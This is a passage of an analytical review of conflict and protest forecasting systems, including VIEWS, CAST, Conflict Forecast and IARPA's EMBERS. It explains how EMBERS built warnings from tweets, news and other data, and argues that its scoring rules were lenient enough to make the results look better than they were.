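The best-known country model before ICEWS needed no event data at all. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010), in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, developed it for the Political Instability Task Force, the CIA-funded group that later sponsored POLECAT. It forecast the start of civil wars, genocides and sudden collapses of democracy or central authority two years ahead, using four inputs:

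- the type of political regime
- infant mortality, compared with the world average
- whether at least four neighbouring countries had a major armed conflict
- whether the state discriminated against a minority

Regime type was the strongest predictor of instability. The odds of instability were more than 30 times higher in partial democracies with bitterly divided factions than in full autocracies. The model correctly classified over 80% of the countries that became unstable and over 80% of those that did not. Goldstone and colleagues also tried many more variables and a neural network, but neither substantially improved the predictions.

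Their test was harder than those of the ICEWS models in one respect, because it left out countries already in crisis. They forecast each year from 1995 to 2004 using only earlier data. Of the 21 onsets, 18 occurred in countries the model had placed in the riskiest fifth. But 233 other cases in that fifth remained stable, so only about 7% of the model's warnings were correct. The ranking is still useful for deciding which countries to watch, since the risk outside the top fifth was about 0.3%.

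In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found that the model's predictive power varied a lot over time, peaked in the decade that Goldstone and colleagues had used for their test, and was relatively poor in more recent years. The Arab uprisings were part of the problem, because they happened in autocracies, which the model rated as fairly safe. But Bowlsby and colleagues found that the uprisings did not fully explain the decline, and that a model of nonviolent uprisings and one of armed conflict had similar problems. They concluded that the causes of instability change over time. If so, even a careful test on past data may overstate how well a model will do in the next decade.

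### Forecasts published today

Three public systems continue this work, and none of them forecasts protests or strikes.

| System | Main inputs | What it forecasts | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIEWS | Past violence, economic and social conditions, climate, geography, political institutions | Deaths in conflicts that involve a government | Monthly, up to three years |
| CAST | Recent violence, protests, riots, peace agreements, population, infant mortality, political institutions | Number of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians | Six four-week periods |
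| Conflict Forecast | News topics and past violence | Chance of any conflict death, chance of armed conflict, deaths per head | 3 and 12 months |

### VIEWS and its contests

PRIO and Uppsala University run VIEWS, which publishes new forecasts every month. PRIO (2025) reports that VIEWS correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023. Long wars make such lists easier to predict, and PRIO does not report how many of the ten someone could have identified by repeating the previous year's list.

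VIEWS's forecasts of deaths tend to be cautious. For 2026 it predicted 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine, less than half of the 59,600 that Uppsala's researchers had already recorded for 2025. One reason is that the forecast allows for the possibility of the war ending. A no-change forecast would have predicted at least as many deaths as in 2025, so the final count for 2026 will show which of the two was closer.

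The contests that VIEWS organises show more clearly how much models add. In the first, entrants predicted changes in the number of deaths. Most did worse than the no-change forecast, and even very sophisticated models failed to predict outbreaks in peaceful places.

The second contest asked for probabilities of different death tolls and drew 13 teams. Entrants could forecast whole countries, squares of land about 55 km wide in Africa and the Middle East, or both. PRIO (2024) put all the forecasts on a public dashboard and planned to score them monthly as new data arrived.

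The simplest competing forecasts were benchmarks called "conflictology", which use recent death counts as the possible outcomes for future months. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) describes the basic version, which uses a square's death counts from the previous 12 months. If a square had no deaths in ten of those months, 3 deaths in one and 40 in another, conflictology would forecast, for every coming month, a ten-in-twelve chance of no deaths and a one-in-twelve chance each of 3 and 40 deaths. Another version adds the histories of the eight surrounding squares, and a third uses the past 20 years.

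Conflictology assigns zero probability to any deaths in a place that had none in the past year, so it cannot predict an outbreak there. Yet it was leading the contest in February 2025, partly because about 99% of the monthly observations for individual squares record no deaths. A model's average score therefore improves little when it predicts a rare outbreak, and worsens slightly each time it raises the risk somewhere that stays quiet.

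Some teams also relied on past death counts alone. In one entry's forecast, each of a country's recent counts was equally likely to recur. Its developers acknowledged that it could not predict changes in trend.

HydraNet, the model in *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting*, also relies on violence history, using only the pattern of past conflict across space and time, without political or economic data. Its average precision was higher than that of the 2020 version of VIEWS for all three kinds of violence in the test, although VIEWS had many more inputs, including protest history. This suggests that economic and political data added little that a good model could not learn from past violence. But the test left out the Middle East, and VIEWS has since changed its model.

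Other researchers test new models against VIEWS's archive of live forecasts, which can be unfair to VIEWS. For example, *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares its own model with VIEWS over four six-month periods in 2022 and 2023. VIEWS had issued its forecasts before the events and had optimised its model for horizons of up to 36 months, while the new model was built afterwards for a six-month horizon.

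The choice of error measure also affects these comparisons, because a few wars account for most of the deaths. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which tests another rival to VIEWS, counts 57,166 conflict deaths in Ukraine between August 2024 and July 2025, more than three times as many as in any other country. About 60% of countries had none. If the measure squares each error, missing by 10,000 deaths in Ukraine counts as much as missing by 1,000 in each of 100 countries. A model could therefore get the best score by forecasting one war slightly better than its rivals.

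### CAST

ACLED's CAST forecasts the number of violent events rather than deaths. Its model combines many decision trees and is trained on records going back to January 2018. It makes separate forecasts for provinces, countries and the world, then adjusts them so that the provinces add up to their country's total. It also gives a high and a low estimate based on the size of its past errors in each place.

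ACLED publishes accuracy figures for CAST's earlier forecasts. Its dashboard also shows a moving average, over a period users can choose, to put the forecast in context, but ACLED's methodology gives no score comparing CAST with that average or with a no-change forecast.

ACLED's *CAST monthly results*, whose highlights run to December 2025, lists past forecasts alongside the number of events that occurred. Outside researchers could use it to make the missing comparison between CAST's average error and that of a forecast that repeats the latest four-week count. They would also need to score separately the places where violence rose sharply, since a low average error could come entirely from places where little changed.

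### Conflict Forecast and outbreaks after long peace

Conflict Forecast measures the topics covered in each country's news, whereas ICEWS records individual events. Mueller, Rauh and Seimon (2024), in *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics*, describe how its software reduces more than 5 million articles to 15 topics by grouping words that tend to appear together. For each country and month, it calculates the share of news on each topic, such as politics or the military. A model then combines these shares with the country's history of violence. Mueller and colleagues also publish a version that uses only the news.

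The system counts a country as being in armed conflict if violence kills at least 0.5 people per million inhabitants in a month, which means 20 deaths in a country of 40 million. Its creators tested it on forecasts from January 2010 onwards, retraining the model each month only on earlier data. They chose some of its settings using results from the first few years of that period, which could have inflated the early scores. But the AUC did not fall in later years, so the effect was probably small.

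The results depend heavily on which onsets are counted. For all onsets up to 12 months ahead, the full model caught over half with a precision above 80%. A country with an on-and-off conflict can have many onsets under this definition, because deaths can repeatedly fall below the threshold and rise above it again. Such relapses are much easier to predict than a first outbreak. For onsets after more than five years of peace, precision was around 20% when the model caught 20% of them. At that rate, if ten peaceful countries fell into conflict, the model would correctly predict two and raise about eight false alarms.

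That is still several times better than chance, since only a few percent of peaceful countries have an onset within a year. The news-only version came closer to the full model in these cases and sometimes beat it, because the full model relies so much on past violence. Mueller and colleagues recommend the full model for the best average performance and advise users looking for unexpected outbreaks to consult both versions.

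Mueller and colleagues also compared their forecasts of violence over the next three months with a no-change forecast. Their full model had a lower average error across the whole sample. Its error was about half as large for moderate violence and slightly lower for extreme violence. It did worse than the no-change forecast when there was little or no violence, because they had designed it to detect escalation and it often predicted violence that did not occur.

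Its advantage looks different when the task is only to predict whether the level of violence will rise or fall. The level stayed the same in 89.3% of the 23,890 cases, so a forecast of no change was right that often.

| Outcome | Cases | Full model correct | News-only model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change of level | 21,344 | 87% | 52% |
| Escalation | 1,345 | 71% | 82% |
| De-escalation | 1,201 | 7% | 19% |

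The full model was right in about 82% of cases, which is worse than the no-change forecast. But it caught 71% of the escalations, about 950, while a no-change forecast can never catch any. It also wrongly predicted a change in about 2,800 cases where the level stayed the same. A government able to investigate several false alarms for each real escalation might accept that trade-off, but one that wanted to send aid or peacekeepers based on a single forecast probably would not.

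More detailed political data have not solved the problem of forecasting onsets either. Soltani, Springman and Wibbels (2025), in *New Approaches to Forecasting Civil Violence and Geopolitical Crises*, used monthly data on protests, arrests, censorship and other political events from more than 120 million news articles. On a conventional test covering July to December 2023, their model reached an AUC of 1. But only one conflict began in those six months, in Mali, so the model got a perfect score by ranking that one case highest.

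They then tested the model repeatedly over many periods that together contained more than 60 onsets. The AUC fell to 0.68 for forecasts three months ahead and 0.61 for six months. Soltani and colleagues consider this the more realistic test and describe the results as strong, but the Brier scores were poor. Onsets made up about 1% of the data, so giving every country a 1% chance every month would have scored about 0.01. The model scored 0.07 at three months, so its probabilities were much less accurate than that constant guess, even though it ranked countries better than chance.

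## How EMBERS produced protest warnings

Country-level models estimate risk over a month or longer. IARPA wanted warnings of individual events, each with a date and a city, so it ran the Open Source Indicators program from April 2012 to April 2015. The program also covered elections and disease outbreaks. Its best-known product is EMBERS.

### The Open Source Indicators program

IARPA assumed that people often change how they communicate, shop and travel before a major event, and that some of these changes show up in public data. Its call for proposals, *Open Source Indicators (OSI) Program* (2011), lists web searches, blogs, internet traffic, financial markets, traffic webcams and Wikipedia edits as possible sources. Researchers had already used some of these individually to spot disease outbreaks early, but few had tried to combine them.

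Before the competition opened, the program's manager, Matheny, asked prospective teams for methods that favoured "volume, rather than depth" (*Open Source Indicators (OSI) Proposers' Day Briefing*, 2011). Software would extract simple features, such as word counts, from huge amounts of data. Matheny reasoned that errors in individual signals would cancel out in the total, so off-the-shelf language software would be good enough.

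IARPA also let experts help build and train a system, but no one could guide it or filter its output when it produced warnings. Every warning needed an audit trail listing the evidence and the weight the system had given it. IARPA would not fund research on events in the United States or on tracking specific individuals. It chose Latin America as the test region partly because some countries there had many events and others few, and because the press covered the region well enough to check the warnings.

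Three teams competed, led by Virginia Tech and two research companies, Raytheon BBN and HRL Laboratories. HRL's team searched social media for announcements of protests. Compton, Lee and colleagues (2014) note in *Using publicly visible social media to build detailed forecasts of civil unrest* that social media is useful to organisers because posts appear within seconds and often get around censorship. One of HRL's early methods looked for tweets that contained protest words and an explicit date, such as a month and a number. The Virginia Tech team pointed out in a paper on its own method, *Capturing Planned Protests from Open Source Indicators* (Muthiah, Huang and colleagues, 2016), that HRL's method could not interpret "tomorrow" or "next Tuesday".

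Virginia Tech won the program's forecasting tournament in March 2014, according to its project flyer, *EMBERS*, which puts the contract at over $15 million. EMBERS then took on several members of the other teams, Goodman (2015) reported in Newsweek's *The EMBERS Project Can Predict the Future With Twitter*. Raytheon BBN then built some of the social media models for EMBERS.

### What EMBERS sent out

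EMBERS went live in November 2012 in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Mexico, Paraguay, Uruguay and Venezuela. The team added seven countries in the Middle East and North Africa in July 2014.

By early 2014, EMBERS was issuing about 40 warnings a day. Each protest warning gave a date, a city and a probability, and specified whether the protest would be violent. It also gave one of eleven population groups, such as labor, education or the general population, and one of seven classes of reason, such as housing or wages.

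Doyle, Katz and colleagues (2014) report in *The EMBERS Architecture for Streaming Predictive Analytics* that EMBERS took in about 4.6 million messages and produced about 50 predictions each day, or one for every 92,000 messages. Some of the data, such as satellite weather measurements, were used only for disease forecasts.

### Preparing a tweet for the models

Ramakrishnan and colleagues illustrate the early stages with a Spanish tweet announcing that a workers' union would meet "mañana" (tomorrow). EMBERS first had to recognise such a tweet as Latin American. Only about 5% of tweets had coordinates, and these came disproportionately from wealthier people with smartphones, so the team also used place labels attached to tweets, locations in users' profiles and place names in the text.

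The software then identified the language, split the text into words, reduced each word to its dictionary form and marked names and dates. A separate program used the date of the tweet to work out that "mañana" meant January 15, 2013. In longer texts, it also used the surrounding words. According to Muthiah and colleagues, this step was right just over 80% of the time, so nearly one date in five was wrong before the text reached any model.

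Finally, the software assigned the message to a city. For tweets, it used coordinates when available, then Twitter's place labels, then the profile and the text. It then sent the message to the prediction models, which worked independently of one another.

| Model | Inputs | What leads to a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Planned protest | News, blogs, tweets, Facebook event pages | A phrase announcing a protest, with a future date |
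| Volume-based | Daily counts of protest words, exchange rates, Tor use, ICEWS, GDELT | A high estimated chance of protest the next day |
| Dynamic query expansion | Tweets | A cluster of tweets about one grievance in one area |
| Cascades | Tweets and the links between users | Protest messages spreading widely from user to user |
| Baseline | Gold Standard Report | The same kind of protest at least twice in three months |

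### Planned protests

The most direct model looked for announcements of upcoming protests. The team had checked how 288 protests came about and found advance notice of 225 (78%). Another 49 were clearly spontaneous, and 14 were uncertain. Advance notice makes sense because a protest is more likely to draw a large crowd if people know when and where to go.

To find announcements, the team began with four nouns (demonstration, march, protest and strike) and combined them with verbs such as "plan", "prepare" and "announce". They translated the combinations into Spanish and Portuguese. Software then searched sentences that contained one of the nouns and a future date for other words with the same grammatical relation to the noun as the original verbs. After an expert reviewed the results, the model had 112 phrases for news and blogs and 156 for tweets.

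The model could match a phrase even when the wording varied. For example, the rule "plan protest", with a limit on the distance between the words, matched "The students are planning a couple big protests tomorrow". The model ignored matching sentences that did not mention a future date. A simple classifier then assigned a population group and a reason for the protest based on the wording.

The union's tweet would probably have failed at this point, because a meeting is not a protest. If the union had announced a strike for the next day, the phrase and date would have matched. The tweet would also have needed at least 20 retweets, a threshold the team set to avoid false alarms. If it had reached that threshold, the model could have produced a warning for January 15, probably with labor as the group. The threshold could also make the model miss a genuine call to protest in a small town, which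 might never reach 20 retweets.

Facebook was easier to use. The model searched for public event pages that mentioned protest, and most of them already gave the date, the place and the kind of people involved.

News articles were harder to match to one location because they often mention several places. Muthiah and colleagues describe an article in which students who had rallied in Caracas called a march for the following Sunday. The article also mentioned the districts of Chacao and El Rosal and quoted the mayor of Baruta. The software treated each place name as a clue, gave more weight to larger places, and gave half as much weight to places that appeared only in the name of a person or organisation.

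The method, called probabilistic soft logic, assigns each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. For a rule of the form "if A, then B", the software measures how far the rule falls short:

$$d = \max(0,\; A - B)$$

Suppose the clues support Caracas to a degree of 0.6 but the software currently rates it at 0.1, a shortfall of 0.5. The software adjusts all its ratings together to make the weighted shortfalls as small as possible, so clues for one place can lower the ratings of others. In the example, Caracas received the highest rating, 0.42, followed by Baruta and Chacao at 0.26 each. A town in Cuba named Venezuela was rated 0.05, and a town in Colombia named El Rosal was rated 0.001.

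### Word counts, exchange rates and Tor

The volume-based model was closest to what IARPA had asked for. *Combining Heterogeneous Data Sources for Civil Unrest Forecasting* (Korkmaz, Cadena and colleagues, 2015) describes a version with almost 3,000 inputs per day for each country. About 97% were counts of 962 protest-related words, phrases and names in tweets, news and blogs. A text counted only if it contained at least three of them. The other inputs included the exchange rate against the dollar, event data from ICEWS and GDELT, and the number of requests to Tor, a network that hides its users' identity and location.

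The model used one day's inputs to estimate the probability *P* of a protest on the next day:

$$\log\frac{P_{t+1}}{1-P_{t+1}} = \beta_0 + \sum_{j}\beta_j x_{j,t}$$

Each *x* is an input, such as the number of times "huelga" (strike) appeared in tweets that day, and each *β* is the weight the model gives it. Korkmaz and colleagues had more inputs than days of data, of which there were only 669. In that situation, an ordinary regression can fit the past perfectly by picking up coincidences, so they used Lasso, which penalizes the total size of the weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. The inputs with nonzero weights differed from country to country.

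In Brazil, the word "racismo" became frequent on Twitter before a protest against racism, and exchange rate movements raised the forecast before protests about financial concerns. In Venezuela, Tor use and the word "represión" both rose before protests. Korkmaz and colleagues present these as case studies, so they illustrate how the model works but not how often such signs are reliable. The model also benefited from having several sources. For example, blogs reflected a surge of Venezuelan protests around May 2014 that did not appear in Twitter counts.

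ICEWS and GDELT were weak predictors, which surprised the researchers. The result is less surprising given that the daily counts in both databases matched the Gold Standard Report poorly in the 2016 audit.

If the model forecast a protest, other software examined the tweets to estimate the city, the group and the reason.

### Finding new protest vocabulary

The dynamic query expansion model built a new vocabulary from current tweets to catch unexpected grievances that a fixed list of words would miss. In 2014, for example, Venezuelans protested over a shortage of toilet paper, which was not on any list of protest terms.

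It started with a few general words, such as "protest", "march" and "strike", and collected the tweets that contained them. It then ranked the other words in those tweets, favouring those that appeared in many of them but were uncommon on Twitter in general. It used the top words to collect more tweets and find more words, repeating the process until the list stopped changing, usually after three to five rounds. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Unsupervised Spatial Event Detection in Targeted Domains*, give an example from Mexico in which the general words led to #YoSoy132, the hashtag of a movement protesting against electoral fraud. By early 2013 the top term was #CNTE, the initials of a teachers' organisation.

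EMBERS then grouped the tweets by both place and topic. Grouping by place alone would have merged separate protests in the same city, such as those that #YoSoy132 and the city's sanitation workers held in Mexico City on September 27, 2012.

Zhao and colleagues present this as a way of detecting events. Traditional media did not report some of the protests it found in that day's tweets until several days later. Such early detection is useful to an analyst, but it is not forecasting. Under EMBERS's lead-time rule, though, a warning about a protest already under way could still count.

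### Cascades on Twitter

The cascades model measured how protest messages spread. *Forecasting Social Unrest Using Activity Cascades* (Cadena, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2015) defines a cascade as a chain of tweets in which each user posts soon after someone they follow. In an example with a one-hour limit, Ana tweets about a march at noon, and two of her followers, Bruno and Carla, tweet about protests at 12:20 and 12:50. Diego, who follows Bruno but not Ana, tweets at 1:10. All four tweets belong to the same cascade, because Diego posted within an hour of Bruno. The cascade ends when no follower posts within the limit. A second version links users who mention or retweet one another.

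The method uses only tweets with at least three protest-related keywords, so that people in the same cascade are probably discussing related subjects, but it does not check whether Diego was responding to Bruno. The keyword filter reduced 354 million tweets from Brazil, Mexico and Venezuela to about 11.8 million, or 3.3%. The data were a 10% sample of all tweets, so tweets must have been missing from many real chains.

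Large cascades are rare, so they suggest that something unusual is happening. Each day, the model estimated the chance of a protest the next day from features of the cascades, such as their duration and the number of tweets and participants. Cadena and colleagues found that it forecast protests one or two days ahead of the news reports. Their study forecast only whether and when a protest would happen.

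### Repeating recent history

The baseline model searched the last three months of the Gold Standard Report for combinations of place, reason, group and day of the week that had occurred at least twice. It forecast that they would occur again two weeks later, without using current news or social media. A typical warning might be that farmers would protest against taxes in Rio de Janeiro on a Wednesday.

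This works for regular events, such as the weekly gatherings of mothers of the disappeared in Argentina and Chile. But the model could not forecast the two-thirds of combinations that appeared only once in a typical three-month period. Unlike this model, the base-rate model that the team used as a benchmark did not require a repeat.

The set of models varied between versions. *Bayesian Model Fusion for Forecasting Civil Unrest* (Hoegh, Leman and colleagues, 2015) describes a version for Argentina, Brazil and Mexico that used a spatial scan instead of the cascades model. The scan looked for clusters of protest-related tweets that grew over three consecutive periods.

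### Combining the models

Hoegh and colleagues considered building one large model that would use every source. It could have learned, for example, that Facebook and Twitter reinforce each other in one country but reach different groups in another. They preferred separate models because these needed less computing power and because the team could add or remove one without rebuilding the rest. However, several models could issue warnings about the same protest, so EMBERS needed a final stage, called fusion.

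If two warnings had the same place, reason, group and date, fusion discarded the later one. If only the dates differed, and by no more than two days, it treated the later warning as an update. It also used past protests to fill in missing details. For example, if a model predicted a protest in a city but not who would take part, fusion filled in the group based on who had protested there before.

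If a model predicted a combination of place, reason and group with little precedent, fusion could also move the warning to a nearby city where such protests were more common. Ramakrishnan and colleagues assumed that a mistaken model would usually still have the right region. They acknowledged that an unlikely prediction might be correct, but gave no rule for telling a correct one from a mistake. This correction probably improves the average warning while making the system worse at forecasting a protest somewhere new.

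Finally, a fusion step filtered the warnings. One method predicted how closely each warning would match a real event and withheld those that scored below a chosen threshold. Hoegh and colleagues developed another, which grouped similar warnings and used which models had contributed to each group to estimate the chance that it was right. This method accounted for overlap between the models. Four of the five used Twitter, so agreement among those four could reflect a single burst of tweets and was weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources.

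The decision then depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. In the simplest version of such a rule, a false alarm costs *F*, a missed protest costs *M*, and the system should release a warning if its probability *p* satisfies

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If missing a protest is three times as bad as raising a false alarm, a warning system should release any warning that is more than 25% likely to be correct. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. EMBERS had a similar setting for trading precision against recall.

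The system archived the messages and processing steps behind every warning, and analysts could look them up on a dashboard. In their review of EMBERS's first four years, Muthiah and colleagues reproduce an automated summary of a warning for Caracas on February 18, 2014. The warning's sources included an article from February 17, and the summary included supporters' plans to march to the Interior Ministry on the 18th. The warning listed the population group as business, although the summary listed students and an opposition leader among the main participants.

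EMBERS issued warnings without a person approving each one, but it relied heavily on the Gold Standard Report, a list that MITRE compiled by hand. The system used this list to train models, generate the baseline's warnings, fill in missing details and decide which warnings to withhold. Covering a country without such a list would have been much harder.

### Announcements and indirect signs

During Brazil's mass protests of June 2013, about 68% of EMBERS's warnings came from the planned protest model, so at least in that period, the system mostly found protests that people had already announced. The other models inferred at most 32% of the warnings from less direct signs. The true share was probably lower, because a popular tweet calling for a march could also raise the volume model's word counts, supply new words for query expansion and start a cascade. The baseline model also relied on past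 protests repeating, without using current signs.

The team's accounts of the Brazilian protests differ. The four-year review attributes the 68% to the important role of social networks and the news media in organising the protests. The paper on the planned protest model stresses how spontaneous they were, and gives this as the reason the model tracked them less well than Venezuela's 2014 protests. Both accounts can be partly right, because the share of warnings that came from announcements does not show what share of the protests had been announced.

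IARPA's original idea included evidence about shopping and travel, but this played almost no role in EMBERS's protest warnings. EMBERS collected data on cancelled restaurant reservations, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues do not list it as an input to any of the five protest models. The volume model used one number a day each for exchange rates and Tor use, and a later version added food prices.

Relying on announcements also made accurate language processing more important than Matheny had expected. Errors in millions of word counts may cancel out, but a wrong date in a single article can put a warning on the wrong day. In early 2015 the team switched to a new date program with poor rules for Portuguese, and the planned protest model missed many announcements in Brazil just as large protests began there.

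## How EMBERS was scored and what the scores show

EMBERS is unusual among unrest forecasting systems because outsiders graded it while it was running. IARPA set the scoring rules, and MITRE compiled the list of protests without the developers' involvement. Because the forecasts were made live, the scores avoid the data leakage that inflates many retrospective tests. However, the rules for deciding that a warning had come true were lenient, which makes the scores less impressive.

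### The Gold Standard Report

Each entry in MITRE's monthly list of protests reported in newspapers gave the protest's date, place and reason, whether it was violent, which group took part, and the date a newspaper reported it. EMBERS's warnings had matching fields, so scorers could compare a warning with a protest field by field.

Saraf and Ramakrishnan report in *EMBERS AutoGSR* that a team of 15 to 18 political scientists and other experts spent 258 to 358 hours a week producing the list. Both researchers belonged to the EMBERS team, and they built AutoGSR to reduce that work. The software finds articles about protests and suggests entries, which analysts then check.

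Saraf and Ramakrishnan compared AutoGSR with MITRE's list for the last three months of 2015, which gives a rough idea of how well two records of protests drawn from the news agree. In Argentina, AutoGSR found only about half of the protests on MITRE's list. In Brazil it found nearly all of them, but it recorded about four to five times as many protests as MITRE. They attribute the difference in Brazil to a real-time news portal, because AutoGSR counted the portal's developing stories as separate protests. MITRE used only the website of the print newspaper owned by the same media group.

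MITRE counted a protest only if one of the newspapers it used reported it. If EMBERS correctly warned of a small march that only a news portal covered, MITRE scored the warning as a false alarm, so the system's true precision may have been somewhat higher than the official figure.

### The quality score

IARPA wanted to know how closely a warning resembled the protest it predicted. The quality score (QS) adds up four scores, for date, location, event type and population group, each worth up to one point:

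$$QS = DS + LS + ES + PS$$

The date score falls by one-seventh for each day between the predicted date and the actual one:

$$DS = 1-\frac{\min(|\text{event date}-\text{predicted date}|,\,7)}{7}$$

Ramakrishnan and colleagues give two versions of the location score. The simpler one awards a third of a point for the right country, another third if the state is also right, and the last third if the city is right too:

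$$LS = \tfrac{1}{3}l_1+\tfrac{1}{3}l_1l_2+\tfrac{1}{3}l_1l_2l_3$$

Each *l* is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The other version uses the distance in kilometres between the predicted and actual cities:

$$LS = 0.33+0.66\left(1-\frac{\min(\text{distance},\,300)}{300}\right)$$

The event type score gives a third of a point for forecasting civil unrest at all, a third for the right reason and a third for correctly saying whether the protest would be violent. The population score is 1 for the right group and 0 for any other.

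The Quito warning of December 27, 2013 predicted a protest on January 4, but the protest took place on January 2. Its date score is 1 − 2/7 = 0.71. The city, group and reason were right, so if the warning was also right about violence, its quality score is 3.71.

Muthiah and colleagues describe a less exact match in their four-year review. EMBERS forecast a peaceful protest over wages by people in education in Curitiba, Brazil, on March 10, 2013. Scorers matched this forecast with a protest about housing on March 8 in Matinhos, a town 84.5 km away.

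| | Quito | Curitiba |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Location | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Event type | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Population group | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Quality | 3.71 | 3.09 |

The Curitiba warning had the wrong day, the wrong town and the wrong reason, but it still scored 3.09 out of 4. EMBERS's average at the end of the program's second year was 3.1. Some of its warnings were much better and others much worse, but 3.1 out of 4 is better understood as something like the Curitiba warning than as a near-perfect forecast.

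Part of the score is also easy to get. A warning that gets only the day and country right scores 1.67: 1 for the date, 0.33 for the country and 0.33 for predicting civil unrest. If it also correctly predicts that the protest will be peaceful, the method in the Curitiba example adds another 0.33, for a total of 2. A forecast of a peaceful protest somewhere in Mexico next Tuesday could therefore get half the maximum score.

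### Pairing warnings with protests

Each month, scorers matched warnings to protests, using each warning and each protest at most once. A warning could be paired with a protest if the countries matched, the dates were within seven days of each other, and the warning was sent before the news report. From the allowed pairs, scorers chose the set with the highest total quality. They could also use leftover warnings from the month before.

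Suppose EMBERS forecast a teachers' march in Bogotá on May 10 and a truckers' strike in Cali on May 12, but the truckers strike on May 9 and the teachers march on May 13. Each forecast is three days off but otherwise right, so pairing each with the event involving the same group earns 3.57 points each, or 7.14 in total. Pairing them in date order would earn about half as much, because the cities, reasons and groups would all be wrong.

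Critics could object that this method lets an earlier warning match a later event while a later warning matches an earlier event. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore also tried a stricter method that forbids such crossings. In the example, it would rule out keeping both good pairs, so it can exclude sensible matches as well as lucky ones. The stricter method produced fewer matches and lower quality, but EMBERS still consistently outperformed the base-rate model.

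Precision was the share of warnings paired with a protest, and recall was the share of protests paired with a warning. Average quality and average lead time cover only these pairs, so an unmatched warning lowered precision but did not affect average quality.

### IARPA's targets

IARPA set targets that became harder each year. Month 12 fell in the spring of 2013, a few months after EMBERS went live.

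| | Month 12 target | Month 12 result | Month 24 target | Month 24 result | Month 36 target | Month 36 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time (days) | 1 | 3.89 | 3 | 7.54 | 7 | 9.76 |
| Probability score | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Quality | 3.0 | 2.57 | 3.25 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

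EMBERS beat the lead time, probability and precision targets every year. It missed the quality target every year, though by a smaller margin each time, and at the end it missed the recall target by 0.01.

**Lead time** was the easiest target, which surprised Muthiah and colleagues. They attribute this to protests that organisers announced weeks in advance. IARPA's scoring also helped, because it counted the days between the protest and the news report as lead time. Without those days, the Quito warning's lead time falls from nine days to six and the Curitiba warning's from six to five.

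A warning sent after a protest could score higher than a real forecast. One sent on January 3 for a protest in Quito that day could have scored 3.86, while the actual warning scored 3.71. The team's two main papers don't report how many matched warnings came after the event, or the average lead time before the event itself.

The baseline model probably raised the average lead time as well, since it always issued its warnings two weeks ahead. In their paper on the planned protest model, Muthiah and colleagues report that it had an average lead time of 4.08 days in March 2014. EMBERS as a whole averaged 7.54 days at about that time, so other models must have had much longer lead times. The baseline is the most likely source, since the volume-based and cascades models looked only one day ahead. The baseline's long lead time is weak evidence of early detection, because a model that predicts old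 protests will recur can issue its warnings as early as its designers like.

**The probability score** for EMBERS is a reversed Brier score, so higher is better. Giving every warning a probability of 50% would always score 0.75. IARPA's first two targets and EMBERS's first result were all below 0.75.

A tougher comparison is a system that sends the same warnings but gives all of them one probability, equal to its precision *P*. That system would score

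$$1-P(1-P)$$

which comes to about 0.76, 0.94 and 0.89 for the three years. EMBERS scored 0.72, 0.89 and 0.88. The single probability has the benefit of hindsight, but the comparison suggests that EMBERS's individual probabilities added little. They were still useful for sorting warnings, since Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that those with higher probabilities matched a protest more often.

Quality was the hardest target, because a small improvement in one of the four parts barely moves the total. The last target may also have been close to the highest score anyone could achieve. Saraf and Ramakrishnan used almost the same formula to score AutoGSR's entries, which came from articles about protests that had already happened, against MITRE's. The 27 monthly country scores they report range from 2.71 to 3.60 and average 3.25. If two readings of the news agree only this closely, a perfect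 forecaster would probably struggle to reach 4, since analysts can reasonably disagree about whether a march was about wages or economic policy.

EMBERS's final 3.4 does not mean that it described future protests better than AutoGSR described past ones. EMBERS withheld warnings it predicted would score badly, and it trained on MITRE's list, so it could learn how MITRE's analysts usually classified a protest. The two figures also come from different months.

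### What precision and recall depended on

EMBERS's forecasts of individual protests had high final precision (0.87) and recall (0.79), but the matching rules made both figures easier to reach in countries with frequent protests. If a country has 100 protests a month, spread evenly, about 50 of them fall within seven days of any given date. A warning for almost any day can then match a protest, as long as those protests have not all been matched to other warnings.

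Matched warnings and matched protests are equal in number, so dividing recall by precision gives the number of warnings per protest. For every 100 protests, EMBERS sent about 136 warnings at month 12, 69 at month 24 and 91 at month 36. Between months 12 and 24, as warnings per protest roughly halved, recall fell from 0.80 to 0.65 and precision rose from 0.59 to 0.94.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues' results for each country in a single month, around the end of 2013, show the pattern. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

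| Country | Recall | Precision | Warnings per 100 protests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 1.00 | 0.45 | 222 |
| Uruguay | 1.00 | 0.46 | 217 |
| Argentina | 1.00 | 0.55 | 182 |
| El Salvador | 1.00 | 0.69 | 145 |
| Mexico | 1.00 | 0.71 | 141 |
| Ecuador | 1.00 | 0.77 | 130 |
| Venezuela | 0.84 | 0.73 | 115 |
| Chile | 0.82 | 0.89 | 92 |
| Paraguay | 0.65 | 1.00 | 65 |
| Colombia | 0.59 | 0.94 | 63 |

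EMBERS sent more warnings than there were protests in seven countries, and in six of them every protest was matched to a warning. In Paraguay, where it sent fewer warnings than there were protests, every warning was matched to a protest. In those six countries and Paraguay, precision and recall depend only on how many warnings EMBERS sent for each protest. Very skilful forecasts would produce the same figures as a list of random dates in a country with enough unrest. Venezuela, Chile and Colombia are close to this pattern.

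Ramakrishnan and colleagues published only the base-rate model's quality score. The model's precision and recall for the same months, with the same number of warnings, would have settled the question. Quality is therefore the more informative measure, even though some of its points are easy to earn, because it falls when a warning has the wrong city, group or reason.

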